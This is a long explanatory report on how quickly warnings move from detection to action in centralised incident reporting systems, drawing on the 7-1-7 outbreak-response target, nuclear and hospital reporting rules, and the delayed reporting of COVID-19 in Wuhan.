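# Speed of escalation from detection to action in centralised incident reporting

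## What centralised incident reporting is and what happens between a warning and a response

In centralised incident reporting, people or companies in many places send warnings about safety problems to one office, called the central body, which is responsible for acting on them. Health ministries use it to catch outbreaks, hospitals to track errors in care, and aviation and nuclear regulators to learn of faults before they cause accidents. Banking supervisors also have versions of it, and a 2025 California law extended it to companies that train the most capable AI models. The central body may be part of a government or a single organisation, as long as reports from many places have to go there.

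An invented case shows the steps from warning to response. On Monday morning a nurse in a village clinic treats three children from neighbouring houses, all with the same bloody diarrhoea. She usually sees one such child a month. That afternoon she phones the regional health office and leaves a message. The duty officer has forty other messages and reaches hers on Tuesday. He rings back to check the number of cases and makes the report his top priority. He suspects the village well but has no power to close a public well, so on Wednesday he passes the case to the health ministry, which orders the well shut on Thursday morning.

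The warning went through five steps: detection, notification, triage, escalation and action. Detection happens when a person or an automatic monitor first registers a signal as unusual. A signal is an observation that may point to a problem but has not yet been assessed; the three children might have had unrelated stomach upsets. Public health workers use finer categories. In the World Health Organization's field guide *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), a signal becomes an "event" once somebody has verified it, and an "alert" only if a risk assessment then finds that it calls for intervention. A signal can come either from clinics' routine counts of listed diseases, when a count exceeds a preset number, or from an informal report like the nurse's. People still report many incidents, even in some of the workplaces best equipped for automatic detection. *Open Problems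 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Notification is the first report of the signal to the central body or to the next level up. In the village, this is the Monday phone call. Real reporting chains often have more steps. *Developing monitoring and evaluation tools for event-based surveillance* describes a Vietnamese pilot project in which village health workers reported by phone or in person to the commune health station, which screened out irrelevant reports. The district then verified the remaining reports, and the province rated the risk, which determined the kind of response.

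Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by urgency. A reporting threshold is the level of seriousness or certainty at which somebody must make a report or pass it on. Central offices need both because they receive far more reports than they can investigate. WHO (2018) put the monthly intake of its outbreak detection work at 500,000 pieces of information. Automatic filters and human screeners cut these to 5,000 signals, verification left 300 events to investigate, and ten, or one for every 500 signals, went on to a formal risk assessment. Filtering this heavily works only if the screeners rarely discard a signal that matters, and these counts don't show how often they do.

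Escalation means passing a report to someone with more authority because the people who have it are unable or not authorised to settle it. It depends on decision rights, the rules on who may order a given action. The regional officer believed the nurse but escalated her report because the right to close a well belonged to the ministry. Some organisations also keep a bypass channel, which lets a warning reach a decision-maker outside the usual chain. If the nurse had had a ministry number to ring, she could have skipped the regional office and its forty messages.

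Action is the first step that limits the harm, such as closing a site, stopping a system or warning those at risk, and the detection-to-action time runs from detection to that step. Work that only produces knowledge does not count as action. In its outbreak guide, WHO uses "response" more loosely to include monitoring an event or sending a field team, so an office can respond on the first day while the village is still drinking from the well. In the village, the detection-to-action time was three days. The nurse took a few hours of that, and for much of the rest the report was waiting on somebody's desk.

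Reporting can begin before anyone has come to harm. Here, an incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. In an example from WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), a unit of blood is placed on the wrong patient's line, but somebody notices the error before the transfusion starts. Hospitals commonly count near misses as incidents. In AI, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions differ on this point, and that most of the policy-oriented ones cover only harm that has already happened. This affects speed because a rule that covers only actual harm cannot require a report until the harm has happened.

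### Why fields centralise

One reason to report incidents to a central office is that some patterns are invisible from any single place. If five clinics in different villages each saw one sick child, none of the five nurses would think it odd, and only an office with all five reports could notice that the villages shared a water supply. Sidhu and colleagues make the same point about AI, where signs of trouble are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, and nobody sees all of them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that pooled reports can expose a weakness common to several systems, which their developers can then fix together.

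The other reason is distrust. Local officials may have caused the problem, or may expect the blame for it, and so may not pass a report on. China built its disease reporting system after the 2003 SARS epidemic partly to get round such officials. The same worry applies inside organisations. In *The problem with incident reporting*, an article on hospitals, Macrae argues that bad news can get filtered out on its way up when staff report to their own line managers. He contrasts this with airlines, where an independent safety team typically runs the system and answers to the board.

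Centralising costs at least one extra handover, often to people who know less about the village than the nurse does.

### Where a warning can stop

A warning can fail to produce action at four points. Nobody may recognise the signal, as when the three children come in on different days and see different staff, so no one connects the cases. Somebody may recognise the signal but not report it. Somebody may report it, but whoever sorts the reports may judge it below the threshold. Or the report may pass that check, but nobody may act on it. Failures of recognition call for better training, tests and monitors, which are a large separate subject. This report covers the other three failures, where somebody has already recognised the signal.

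People who don't report a problem aren't necessarily hiding it. *Fix and forget or fix and report* studies problems that front-line hospital staff can solve on the spot. A practitioner about to give a drug sees that the dose is far too high, queries it and gives the right one. She can then file a report or move on to her other work. If she moves on, nobody in the room is harmed, but whatever produced the wrong dose is still in place for the next patient. The village nurse would face a similar choice after telling three families to boil their water. If she didn't report the problem, she would still have helped those families faster than any ministry could, but the next village on the same water supply would have heard nothing.

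Staff have complained about all three of these later failures. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* analyses 65 remarks from 52 healthcare professionals who, when asked about their reporting systems, described faults in how their organisations process reports. Nineteen were complaints that reporting rarely leads to concrete change, seven concerned blame or the fear of consequences, and four were complaints that the people handling reports underestimate them. The sample is small and limited to people with complaints, so it cannot show how common each failure is. The remarks do suggest that one failure may lead to another, since staff who expect nothing to come of a report have little reason to file the next. WHO lists that expectation among the causes of under-reporting in healthcare. In the studies it cites, reporting systems picked up only 7–15% of adverse events,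 meaning incidents that did preventable harm to a patient.

### Learning from reports and raising an alarm

Incident reporting serves two different purposes. A learning system gathers many reports, often over years, so that analysts can find causes and patterns. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, splits this process into three stages: detection, analysis, and learning, which ends in some change of understanding or practice. Escalation is not one of these stages, and usually little is lost if the analysis takes a month. An alarm system is meant to get a single report, within hours, to somebody who can act on it.

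The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires both prompt phone notifications and later written reports. The time limits are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must phone the commission's operations centre within one hour of declaring an emergency, four hours of starting a shutdown required by its technical specifications, or eight hours of an event that seriously degrades its main safety barriers. Under *Licensee event report system*, it must send a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event.

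The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, explains the division. The phone calls are for cases where the commission may have to act at once, or needs accurate facts quickly because the public is worried. The written reports set out root causes and repairs, and engineers use them to study trends and look for precursors of accidents. If it is unclear whether something qualifies for a call, the shift will generally phone anyway, because the plant can retract the notification later. Such mistakes are tolerable in an alarm channel but would weaken the evidence engineers use.

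Many hospitals instead put every report into one database, which often does both jobs badly. WHO lists five possible functions of a reporting system: public accountability, response to the patients and families involved, an alert route, a barometer of risk and a foundation for learning. It warns that some of these are not always compatible. Volume is part of the problem, because health services have tended to treat more reports as better, even when the incidents are minor. WHO mentions a large hospital in the English Midlands that gets 30,000 reports a year, or about 80 a day. According to Macrae, falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the British National Health Service's national system. Among so many reports, an urgent one can't be told apart from the rest until somebody reads it.

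Report forms also cause problems when they ask for the causes and categories that analysts want. Nobody knows these in the first hour, so asking for them either delays the report or fills it with guesses. Macrae recalls a saying from aviation safety that early reports are usually wrong, which does little damage when a report only has to start an inquiry. People describe their own mistakes more freely when they expect no punishment, so some learning systems promise confidentiality or anonymity. An urgent warning, however, needs a name and phone number so that someone can call back, and it may bring an inspector the same day. Limiting the database to emergencies does not solve the problem either, because a threshold high enough to keep the queue short also excludes the near misses that might help an analyst foresee the next accident.

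Whether this conflict is unavoidable, and to what extent, is debatable. According to WHO, most airlines collect large numbers of reports and still find the people and time to investigate most incidents, and it blames the hospitals' backlog on how they set up and manage their systems. This is a fair reply to concerns about volume but a weaker one to concerns about speed, because the response to a contaminated well can't be delayed by a week, as an investigation usually can.

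### Who must report, and who can give orders

Under mandatory reporting, a law or an employer's rule requires particular people or firms to report particular events, usually by a deadline. Voluntary reporting lets anyone entitled to use the system report whatever they think is worth reporting. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the duty typically falls on businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish, and they recommend combining the two for AI. Mandatory reporting can support learning as well as raise alarms. The nuclear rules, for example, require both a call within one hour and a written report within 60 days.

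Mandatory reporting sets a deadline after which failing to report is a breach. This makes lateness visible but does not guarantee compliance. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting may work better for risks that reporters want to see fixed, or where reporting brings some legal protection. A mandatory system also needs a list of which incidents to report. They advise starting with a short list, because systems with over-inclusive criteria have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. A short list will miss incidents its drafters did not foresee, but voluntary reports can capture some of them.

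Central bodies also differ in what they can do with a report. A collecting body receives reports, checks and analyses them, and passes on what it finds. A commanding body can also order somebody to act. For outbreaks, WHO is mainly a collecting body. According to *Global public health intelligence*, its staff scan for signals every day of the year, verify them with national authorities, assess the risk and then inform decision-makers, chiefly WHO itself and its member states. Decisions such as closing a market remain with the government concerned. In American aviation, the two roles belong to separate agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates flying, but NASA runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on its behalf, so pilots can describe their errors to a body that has no power over their licences.

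That separation probably makes people more candid, but it slows the response to an urgent report because the collecting body has to notify somebody else, who may need persuading and may apply a stricter threshold. A commanding body avoids the handover, though people have more to fear from reporting to it. Its authority in an emergency can also be narrower than the word "command" suggests. The NRC's manual defines the commission's primary role in a reactor emergency as monitoring the operator to make sure it recommends the right protective measures for people outside the plant. The operator is responsible for stabilising the reactor.

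## How the time from detection to action is measured

Finding out where a warning is delayed requires recording the date of each step. Public health officials in dozens of countries now date these steps and compare the times with the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it begins, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven more days to complete an early response.

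The proposal came from Frieden, Lee and colleagues in *7-1-7* (2021), an article in *The Lancet*. Thomas Frieden had directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and later started Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit that helps countries prepare for epidemics. Existing assessments scored countries on what they had, such as laboratories and surveillance systems, but those scores had not been enough to predict how well a country would cope with COVID-19. Frieden and colleagues wanted instead to time what countries did in real outbreaks. They also wanted a number that politicians could remember, and pointed to the 90-90-90 goal for HIV, under which 90% of infected people know their status, 90% of those diagnosed get treatment, and 90% of those treated have the virus under control.

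### What the three numbers cover

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to past outbreaks in five countries, and their definitions show what officials have to look up. They need four dates. The date of emergence depends on the disease. If it is not normally present, the outbreak emerges on the day the first linked patient falls ill. If it is always present at some level, the outbreak emerges when cases rise above the usual level by an amount fixed in advance. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day an authority responsible for action first receives a report. The last date is the day officials finish whichever of these seven early response actions apply:

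- start an investigation or send a team
- analyse who is ill and why, and make a first risk assessment
- get laboratory confirmation of the cause
- start proper treatment and infection control in health facilities
- start countermeasures in the affected communities
- start informing and involving the public
- set up a way of coordinating the response

Four of the seven actions count as complete once they have begun. The target also doesn't directly measure the time from detection to action, because it counts the investigation, the analysis and the laboratory result alongside treatment, countermeasures and public warnings, which are the steps that limit harm. Bochner and colleagues found that the first of the seven actions typically came on the day of notification and the last after eight days. The published figures don't show when in that period the first harm-limiting step came.

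In the example of the village with the contaminated well, whether the targets are met depends on how the definitions are read. The outbreak emerges on Monday, when the nurse's three cases push her count over the limit, and is detected the same day. If the regional health office counts as an authority responsible for action, notification also happens on Monday, although that office has no power to close a well. If only the ministry qualifies, notification happens on Wednesday and misses the one-day target. The ministry shuts the well on Thursday. If the laboratory then takes ten days to identify the bacterium, the outbreak misses the response target too, even though the villagers stopped drinking the water within three days.

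The one-day step resembles an older legal duty under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease threats that may cross borders. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Mayigane and Chungong (2024) describe the 7-1-7 step as consistent with the regulations, but they paraphrase the duty as 24 hours from *detecting* an outbreak. The treaty's 24 hours do not include the days officials spend deciding whether an event is serious. The end points also differ, because the 7-1-7 step ends when a report reaches a responsible authority, often a district office, rather than when the government tells WHO.

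WHO uses the 7-1-7 target mainly in Early Action Reviews, for which it issued guidance in 2023. WHO's *Emergency Response Reviews* describes these as quick, country-led checks on how promptly a country detected an event of any size and began to respond. They are meant for the first or second week of an outbreak, while the response can still be changed. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand, WHO has also included the target in its current programme of work, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness, has included it in its results framework.

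### What a delay costs

Such short windows make sense because an outbreak can grow exponentially. If cases double at a steady rate, then

cases when action begins = cases at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

where the doubling time is the number of days in which cases double. Suppose ten people are ill and cases double every three days. A week's delay contains 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.33, doublings, and 2^2.33 is about 5, so the ten cases become about fifty. After two weeks there are about 250. With a doubling time of six days, a week multiplies cases by only 2.2.

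In this formula, a day's delay has the same effect wherever in the chain it falls. If cases double every three days, each day of delay increases the number of cases by 26%. The 7-1-7 target instead sets a separate limit for each of the three stages, and an outbreak must meet all of them. If officials detect an outbreak after one day, notify the authorities two days later and complete the response a day after that, the outbreak misses the target because notification took too long, although the whole sequence lasted four days and cases grew about 2.5-fold. An outbreak that takes the full 15 days allowed meets the target, although cases have grown 32-fold. The share of outbreaks that meet the target is therefore a poor measure of total speed, and it helps to know the number of days as well.

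The formula is also only a rough guide to harm. Growth slows as people take precautions or become immune, and an outbreak of three or four cases may die out on its own. If people catch a disease from a contaminated well and not from each other, the well adds new cases every day until somebody closes it, rather than causing cases to double, so a week's delay adds about a week's worth of cases.

In detailed models, the benefit of faster vaccination varies by disease. The January 2026 instalment of the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) quotes estimates from the Burnet Institute, a medical research organisation, of what would happen if emergency vaccination began after 15 days instead of the current average. Cholera cases would fall by about 80% and meningitis cases by about 35%. Measles cases would fall by up to 55% in places where few people have had the vaccine. Nobody has yet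 observed these reductions across a set of real outbreaks.

### What countries have achieved

The 7-1-7 Alliance, which helps countries adopt the target and pools their data, published the broadest early results. Its *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks from partner countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. Bochner and colleagues had earlier studied 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries chose serious events that reflected their main risks and had usable records, rather than a random sample, and the officials who had handled the events supplied the dates.

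In *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda*, Kakooza, Lamorde and colleagues (2025) describe data collected closer to the time of the events. Between October 2021 and December 2022, rapid response teams collected dates for 42 events. They presented the results for 13 of these within days of detection to Uganda's National Task Force, which coordinates outbreak responses. The task force did not meet for the other 29, which were lower-risk.

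| Outbreaks | Number | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Early response in 7 days | All three | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% | Bochner and colleagues |
| Uganda, 2021–22 | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% | Kakooza and colleagues |
| 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% | 7-1-7 Alliance |

The three sets agree closely, but this may partly reflect overlap, since Uganda took part in the five-country study and may have contributed to the pooled one. In each set, notification was the strongest step and response the weakest. Bochner and colleagues found median times of six days for detection, less than one day for notification and eight days for response. The median response therefore missed its target by one day, though the slowest took 72 days.

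Detection and response times vary widely between diseases, which those averages don't show. In the five-country data, the median response to outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, took three days, and nine of 11 outbreaks met the target. For vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and polio, it took 31 days, and one of ten met the target. Officials took a median of 38 days to detect diseases spread by insects and ticks, but then completed the response in four. Detection was also the weakest step in South Sudan, where Lako, Thon and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* that 50% of the 18 outbreaks they assessed met the detection target and 56% met the response target. A ministry that read only the pooled averages might spend its money on the wrong step.

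The Alliance also recorded the causes of delays, counting 505 bottlenecks in the 148 outbreaks, 227 of them in the early response. Response teams lacked resources in 30% of outbreaks, health workers failed to suspect the disease in 28%, and laboratory confirmation was slow in 27%. One late step can delay the next, because officials may need an investigation team's findings or a laboratory result before they can choose a vaccine or tell the public what to do. Bochner and colleagues recorded 32 obstacles to notification. Seven were reporting failures, in which whoever had detected the event did not tell the relevant authority, and four were faults in electronic reporting, such as missing network coverage.

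The Alliance's January 2026 analysis compared 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease with 484 other outbreaks. Of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks, 39% met the response target and 23% met the full target, compared with 60% and 40% of the others. About 37% of all 593 outbreaks met the full target, which at first sight is an improvement on the 28% in the set published in May 2025.

The cholera figures are a reason not to read this as progress. In the 2025 set, 21% of cholera outbreaks met all three targets. The March 2026 instalment of *7-1-7 data insights* covers 52 cholera outbreaks in six countries, of which 90% met the detection target, 94% the notification target and 62% the response target. At least 46% must have met all three, because the shares that missed each target add up to 54%. Cholera control is unlikely to have improved that much in ten months. More probably, the two sets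 contain different outbreaks from different countries. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* now shows trends by year and region from more than 30 countries, but those countries volunteer their data, so its trends need the same caution.

One country can also dominate a pooled total. The Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (August 2026) summarised studies of 1,680 outbreaks, more than 1,400 of them in Thailand. None of Thailand's hotel outbreaks met the full target. In Zambia, which contributed 35 outbreaks, 60% of cholera events met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards.

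### When the clock starts

Most outbreaks go unnoticed on the day they begin, so investigators have to work out the date of emergence afterwards. They interview patients to look for earlier cases, and move the date back if they find any. A careful investigation can therefore only make a country's detection time look worse, because a less thorough one would have kept the date of the first known case.

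*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) traces the earliest case in Uganda's May 2026 Ebola outbreak to 8 May, when an infected person crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 11 May another patient went to a private hospital in Kampala, where staff did not recognise the disease, and died there on 14 May. That day a community leader alerted the head of the health service. Officials completed the last of the seven response actions on 16 May. Detection took six days, notification less than one and the response two, so Uganda met all three targets.

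Kayiwa and colleagues counted from the border crossing because that was when the risk entered Uganda, which is a reasonable way to judge Uganda's own health system. The five-country study, however, counted from the first symptoms of the first linked patient, who in this case presumably fell ill in Congo before the crossing. If the count had started two days earlier, detection would have taken eight days and missed the target.

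The end of the detection period is just as open to interpretation. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, studied 83 outbreaks reported in WHO's African Region in 2024 and counted detection as complete when the first patient reached a health facility. Suppose a patient arrives on day three and nobody suspects anything until day twenty. Under this definition, detection took three days and notification seventeen. If nobody recorded the event until day twenty, the 7-1-7 definition gives twenty days for detection and perhaps none for notification. The study's medians were four days to detect, less than one to notify and one to start responding, but because the definitions differ, they can't be compared directly with the 7-1-7 figures. Medians also hide the longest delays, such as the 103 days that notification took for meningitis.

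The 7-1-7 definition has a more serious weakness when somebody holds back a warning. It dates detection from the first record, but people notice things before they write them down, and some never write them down. The Ugandan review lists among its bottlenecks a community leader, a member of parliament, who escalated the first signal late. The official timeline includes that delay in the six days of detection and shows notification as instant. The same effect probably explains part of the strong notification results everywhere, because the first record of an outbreak is often the report to the authorities, and then the interval between them is zero however long somebody hesitated beforehand. A better log would also record when anyone first thought the case was odd, although that date would depend on memory and candour. Legal reporting deadlines, including the recent ones for AI companies,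 depend on a similar choice of starting point.

### Outbreaks missing from the figures, and dates nobody checked

Every percentage above is calculated only from known outbreaks, so an outbreak that ends without anyone recording it does not count as a failure of detection. Suppose two countries have ten outbreaks each. The first finds only four, all within a week, and scores 100% on detection. The second finds all ten, six of them within a week, and scores 60%, although it found more outbreaks within a week than the first found in total. Better surveillance can therefore lower a country's score, at least for a while.

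Missing dates further reduce the number of outbreaks that can be measured. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* looked at Ugandan outbreaks from 2018 to 2022 and found complete documentation for 82 of the 129 that qualified. Chaotic responses probably leave worse records than orderly ones, so the excluded outbreaks are probably slower than those that remain. Outside sources can fill some gaps in national records, but only for outbreaks that someone wrote about. The Ugandan analysis took 23 of its dates from journal articles and public alerts. In WHO's African Region, the organisation's staff found about a quarter of the 2018 events through the media, and governments then verified them.

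The targets also give officials a reason to choose convenient dates. A later date of emergence shortens the measured detection time, and that date is often a matter of judgement. An official can also record the coordination mechanism as established on the day of the first phone call. Moving the detection date helps less, because any day taken off notification is added to detection. None of the studies documents a falsified date, but few could have caught one. Moussana and colleagues used questionnaires that governments filled in themselves, without independent audits. Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment may have made the results look better than they were, and say that agreement between assessors still needs testing. Honest errors are also a problem. *Bottleneck and enabler evaluation of avian influenza health event*, a study of a 2023 outbreak in Guatemala, relied on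 people's memories for some steps that had no written records.

So far the rewards for cheating seem modest, because the Alliance anonymises countries' data and its partners use the target mostly to find their own weak points. The rewards could grow if donors tie money to the scores. The best protection is to set the dates as events happen. In South Sudan, national surveillance officers now set the first three dates as soon as an outbreak enters the electronic alert system, and ask for a copy of the clinic's paper register to check the dates.

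### Whether the target has made responses faster

Adopting the target clearly improves record-keeping. Lako and colleagues found usable dates for nine of the 25 outbreaks in South Sudan before the country adopted it in August 2023, and for all nine afterwards. The evidence that adoption also speeds up the response is much weaker. With nine dated outbreaks in each period, only a very large change could be distinguished from chance, and the earlier nine may have usable dates because they were better run than the rest.

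Supporters of the target mostly cite individual successes. Resolve to Save Lives' *Widespread adoption of 7-1-7 in Uganda leads to rapid improvement* describes Kasese district, which first used the target in a measles outbreak in early 2024. A review found that the district had no money set aside for a response and lacked fuel and vehicles, and its leaders began to fix this. The article reports rapid improvement between the measles outbreak and a later outbreak of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. The fixes may well have helped, but a district that had changed nothing could also be expected to look much faster the second time, because in the five-country data the median response took three days for haemorrhagic fevers and 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases.

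Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread* is an opinion piece by Amanda McClelland of Resolve to Save Lives, who co-wrote the original proposal. It counts Uganda's 2025 detection of Ebola among its successes, although detection took ten days and missed the seven-day limit. It draws on outbreaks that countries contained, so it cannot show how often countries that used the target failed. The Alliance concludes from its five country studies that countries which study their own responses get better at responding, but four of the five start counting in the year of adoption or later, which leaves no earlier period to compare.

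*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that detection was also getting faster between 2017 and 2019, before the 7-1-7 target existed. It suggests several possible causes, including WHO's media monitoring and the investment that followed the West African Ebola epidemic. A country that adopted the target in 2021 and sped up afterwards might have improved without it. Kayiwa and colleagues attribute many of the strengths behind Uganda's fast Ebola response in 2026 to capacities built over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks.

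In the strongest before-and-after result that Bochner and colleagues cite, Nigeria's median time to respond fell from six days to two after the country set up a flexible fund for early outbreak investigations. If that result is typical, the 7-1-7 target may help mainly by showing a ministry which obstacle to remove, and countries that measure a delay without paying to fix it should expect little improvement. In Uganda, 17% of the 108 sub-activities in the 2023 operational plan for health security matched recommendations from the 7-1-7 reviews. This shows that the reviews influenced the plan, but their effect on later outbreaks is still to be measured.

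It is also uncertain whether meeting the target reduces illness and death. The formula gives good reason to expect that it does, but Bochner and colleagues list the link between speed and deaths as a question for later research. In Uganda's 2026 outbreak, only five of the 20 confirmed patients had caught the virus inside the country, which Kayiwa and colleagues read as a sign that speed had limited its spread. They also credit contact tracing, border screening and public information campaigns, and a single outbreak can't show how much each contributed.

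A better test would compare the same diseases over the same months in states with and without the target. Researchers could do this in South Sudan, where four of the ten states had begun using the target by mid-2025. But the states without it don't routinely collect the dates, so someone would have to reconstruct them from old records. This proved impossible for 16 of the country's 25 outbreaks before adoption.

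## Why warnings are held back before they reach the centre

The 7-1-7 target dates detection from the first record of an outbreak. If people knew of a problem earlier and did not pass it on, those days count as slow detection. Such delays are hard to study because people who keep quiet rarely leave a record of doing so. The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan, a large city in central China, are an exception, because leaked documents, interviews with doctors and Chinese press reports make it possible to reconstruct much of who knew what in December 2019. The case is also a hard test of centralised reporting, because China had spent years building a system that local officials were not supposed to be able to block.

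### The system China built after SARS

Before the SARS epidemic of 2003, disease reports in China went up one level of government at a time, once a month, and local governments hid outbreaks early in the epidemic. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes the online system that replaced this arrangement in January 2004. When an office in a hospital entered a case, the system automatically alerted the local disease control centre and added the record to a national database that officials in Beijing could also read. The national disease control agency, the China CDC, ran the system, and a former deputy director of the agency, quoted in *Coronavirus* (Guo, 2020), put the cost at 730 million yuan.

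In 2013 China's top health official told legislators that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours. The law professor Shen Kui quotes the speech in *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes*, published in The Regulatory Review. The four hours were counted from the diagnosis of a disease on an official list, so the figure did not show how quickly hospitals would report a disease that doctors could not yet identify.

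In China, doctors could log a patient as having pneumonia of unknown cause, and separate rules applied to those cases. According to Swaine's *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, a hospital had twelve hours to convene experts and had to report immediately if they could not settle on a diagnosis. A 2015 standard gave hospitals two hours to enter an unknown infectious disease in the system.

The system had worked in smaller outbreaks. Steven Lee Myers's *New York Times* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in 2020, describes how it helped with bird flu in 2013, when local authorities had two hours to report each confirmed case. In November 2019 the China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials had taken part in an online drill about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad. The agency's director, Gao Fu,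 had told reporters in March of that year that a new virus would not cause another epidemic on the scale of SARS.

### December 2019 and January 2020

On 16 December a patient came to Wuhan Central Hospital with a high fever that no medicine brought down. Ai Fen, a senior doctor there, was among the first to notice a pattern in such cases. By the end of the month several hospitals had groups of patients with the same unexplained pneumonia, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market. Hospital staff phoned their local disease control offices but entered nothing in the national system. According to Swaine, one hospital also told the city and provincial health authorities, probably on 27 December. By 30 December the local offices had counted 25 cases.

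That day the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice asking them to email it details of unexplained pneumonia cases by 4 p.m. Someone leaked the notice online. The political scientist Dali Yang reports in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that Gao Fu learned of the outbreak from social media, not from the system his agency ran. Gao asked the head of Wuhan's disease control centre why the centre had gone so many days without using the system. The first experts from Beijing reached Wuhan the next morning, and on 1 January the city closed the market.

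Some of the first cases appeared in the national system on 3 January, but by then the obstacles had become more formal. A district official told the doctor who handled reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that staff should report "only after superiors had notified us". Each case needed approval from the city's health commission and then the province's. Doctors at the hospital later said that an instruction to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all". The city also adopted a narrow case definition, which included only patients who had visited the market or had close contact with a patient who had.

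From 5 to 17 January the city reported no new confirmed cases. It then announced four on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist who led a third group of experts from Beijing, announced that the disease was spreading from person to person. Three days later the authorities locked down the city.

The market was closed five days after the hospital's notification on 27 December, so the detection-to-action time is short if it is measured to the first step that limited harm. But closing the market could not stop a virus that was already passing between people, and residents did not hear about that danger for another 19 days. When officials have misunderstood a threat, measuring to the first step can make a slow response look fast.

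### Why the hospitals did not use the system

Lv and colleagues attribute the silence to how authority was divided. The China CDC maintained the system and offered technical advice, but had no authority over hospitals or even its own local branches. Chinese health officials answer both to specialists one level up, who can only advise them, and to the political leaders of their own city or province, who can give them binding orders and influence their promotions. A 2007 law strengthened local leaders by putting local governments in charge of all but the most serious grade of health emergency.

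The reporting rules did little to offset this. The two-hour limit was part of an administrative standard without legal force. The infectious disease law punished people who concealed or delayed reports, but no rule punished a hospital for not using the online system. A hospital that phoned the district office could therefore say it had reported.

The system bypassed the officials between the hospital and Beijing, but doctors still had to go through the hospital's reporting office. Shen points out that hospital heads had to approve the reports, and that they took their lead from the city's health commission, which obeyed the city government.

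Local leaders had reason to prefer silence because their careers depended mainly on social stability and economic growth. Lv and colleagues note that the health commission published no updates during the city's annual political meetings, from 6 to 10 January, and that its daily updates listed no new cases during the province's meetings, from 11 to 17 January. On 18 January officials let a showcase neighbourhood hold its annual New Year banquet, three days after the national health minister had reportedly suggested restricting mass gatherings. The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't prove one. The narrow case definition would have kept the count low in any month, and officials who believed the disease was mild might have allowed the banquet anyway.

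Wuhan's mayor offered a legal defence on state television, saying that a local government could release such information only when authorised. Shen finds some support for this, because the infectious disease law reserved public warnings for national and provincial authorities, while the emergency law required local governments to issue them. This conflict may excuse the city's silence towards its residents, but it does not explain why cases stayed out of the national system. Shen finds a separate gap there, since the infectious disease law did not specify who had to report directly to the China CDC.

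Yang accepts much of the political explanation but adds that officials misread the evidence they had. By New Year's Eve they could draw on clinical, epidemiological and genetic findings, and laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had sequenced part or all of the virus. Officials and experts gave too much weight to infection from animals at the market and too little to possible infection between people. A virologist at the China CDC told a Chinese magazine that Wuhan's leaders seem to have expected the outbreak to fade out, as local outbreaks of bird flu had. The first two groups of experts from Beijing, who had no local careers to protect, also failed to establish that the virus was spreading between people.

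Withheld reports and misjudgment in Beijing explain different parts of the delay. Because reports were withheld, Beijing learned of the outbreak from a leak. Withholding them delayed the news by between three days, counting from 27 December, and two weeks, counting from the first puzzling patients. For the next three weeks, Beijing knew about the outbreak but misjudged it.

The later weeks probably mattered more. The *New York Times* investigation cites one study in which acting a week earlier in mid-January would have cut infections by two-thirds, and another in which acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of cases. Infections doubling every four to five days would produce both results. Experts from Beijing were already in the city on 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown. A perfect reporting system would have brought them sooner, but they would still have had to reach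 the right conclusion.

However, local officials withheld facts even after the central body had staff on the spot, which led to some of the misjudgement that Yang describes. An anonymous member of the second group of experts said they had asked repeatedly whether doctors and nurses were falling ill and were always told that they were not, which turned out to be false. The case definition had a similar effect, because counting only people linked to the market could not show that the virus had spread beyond it.

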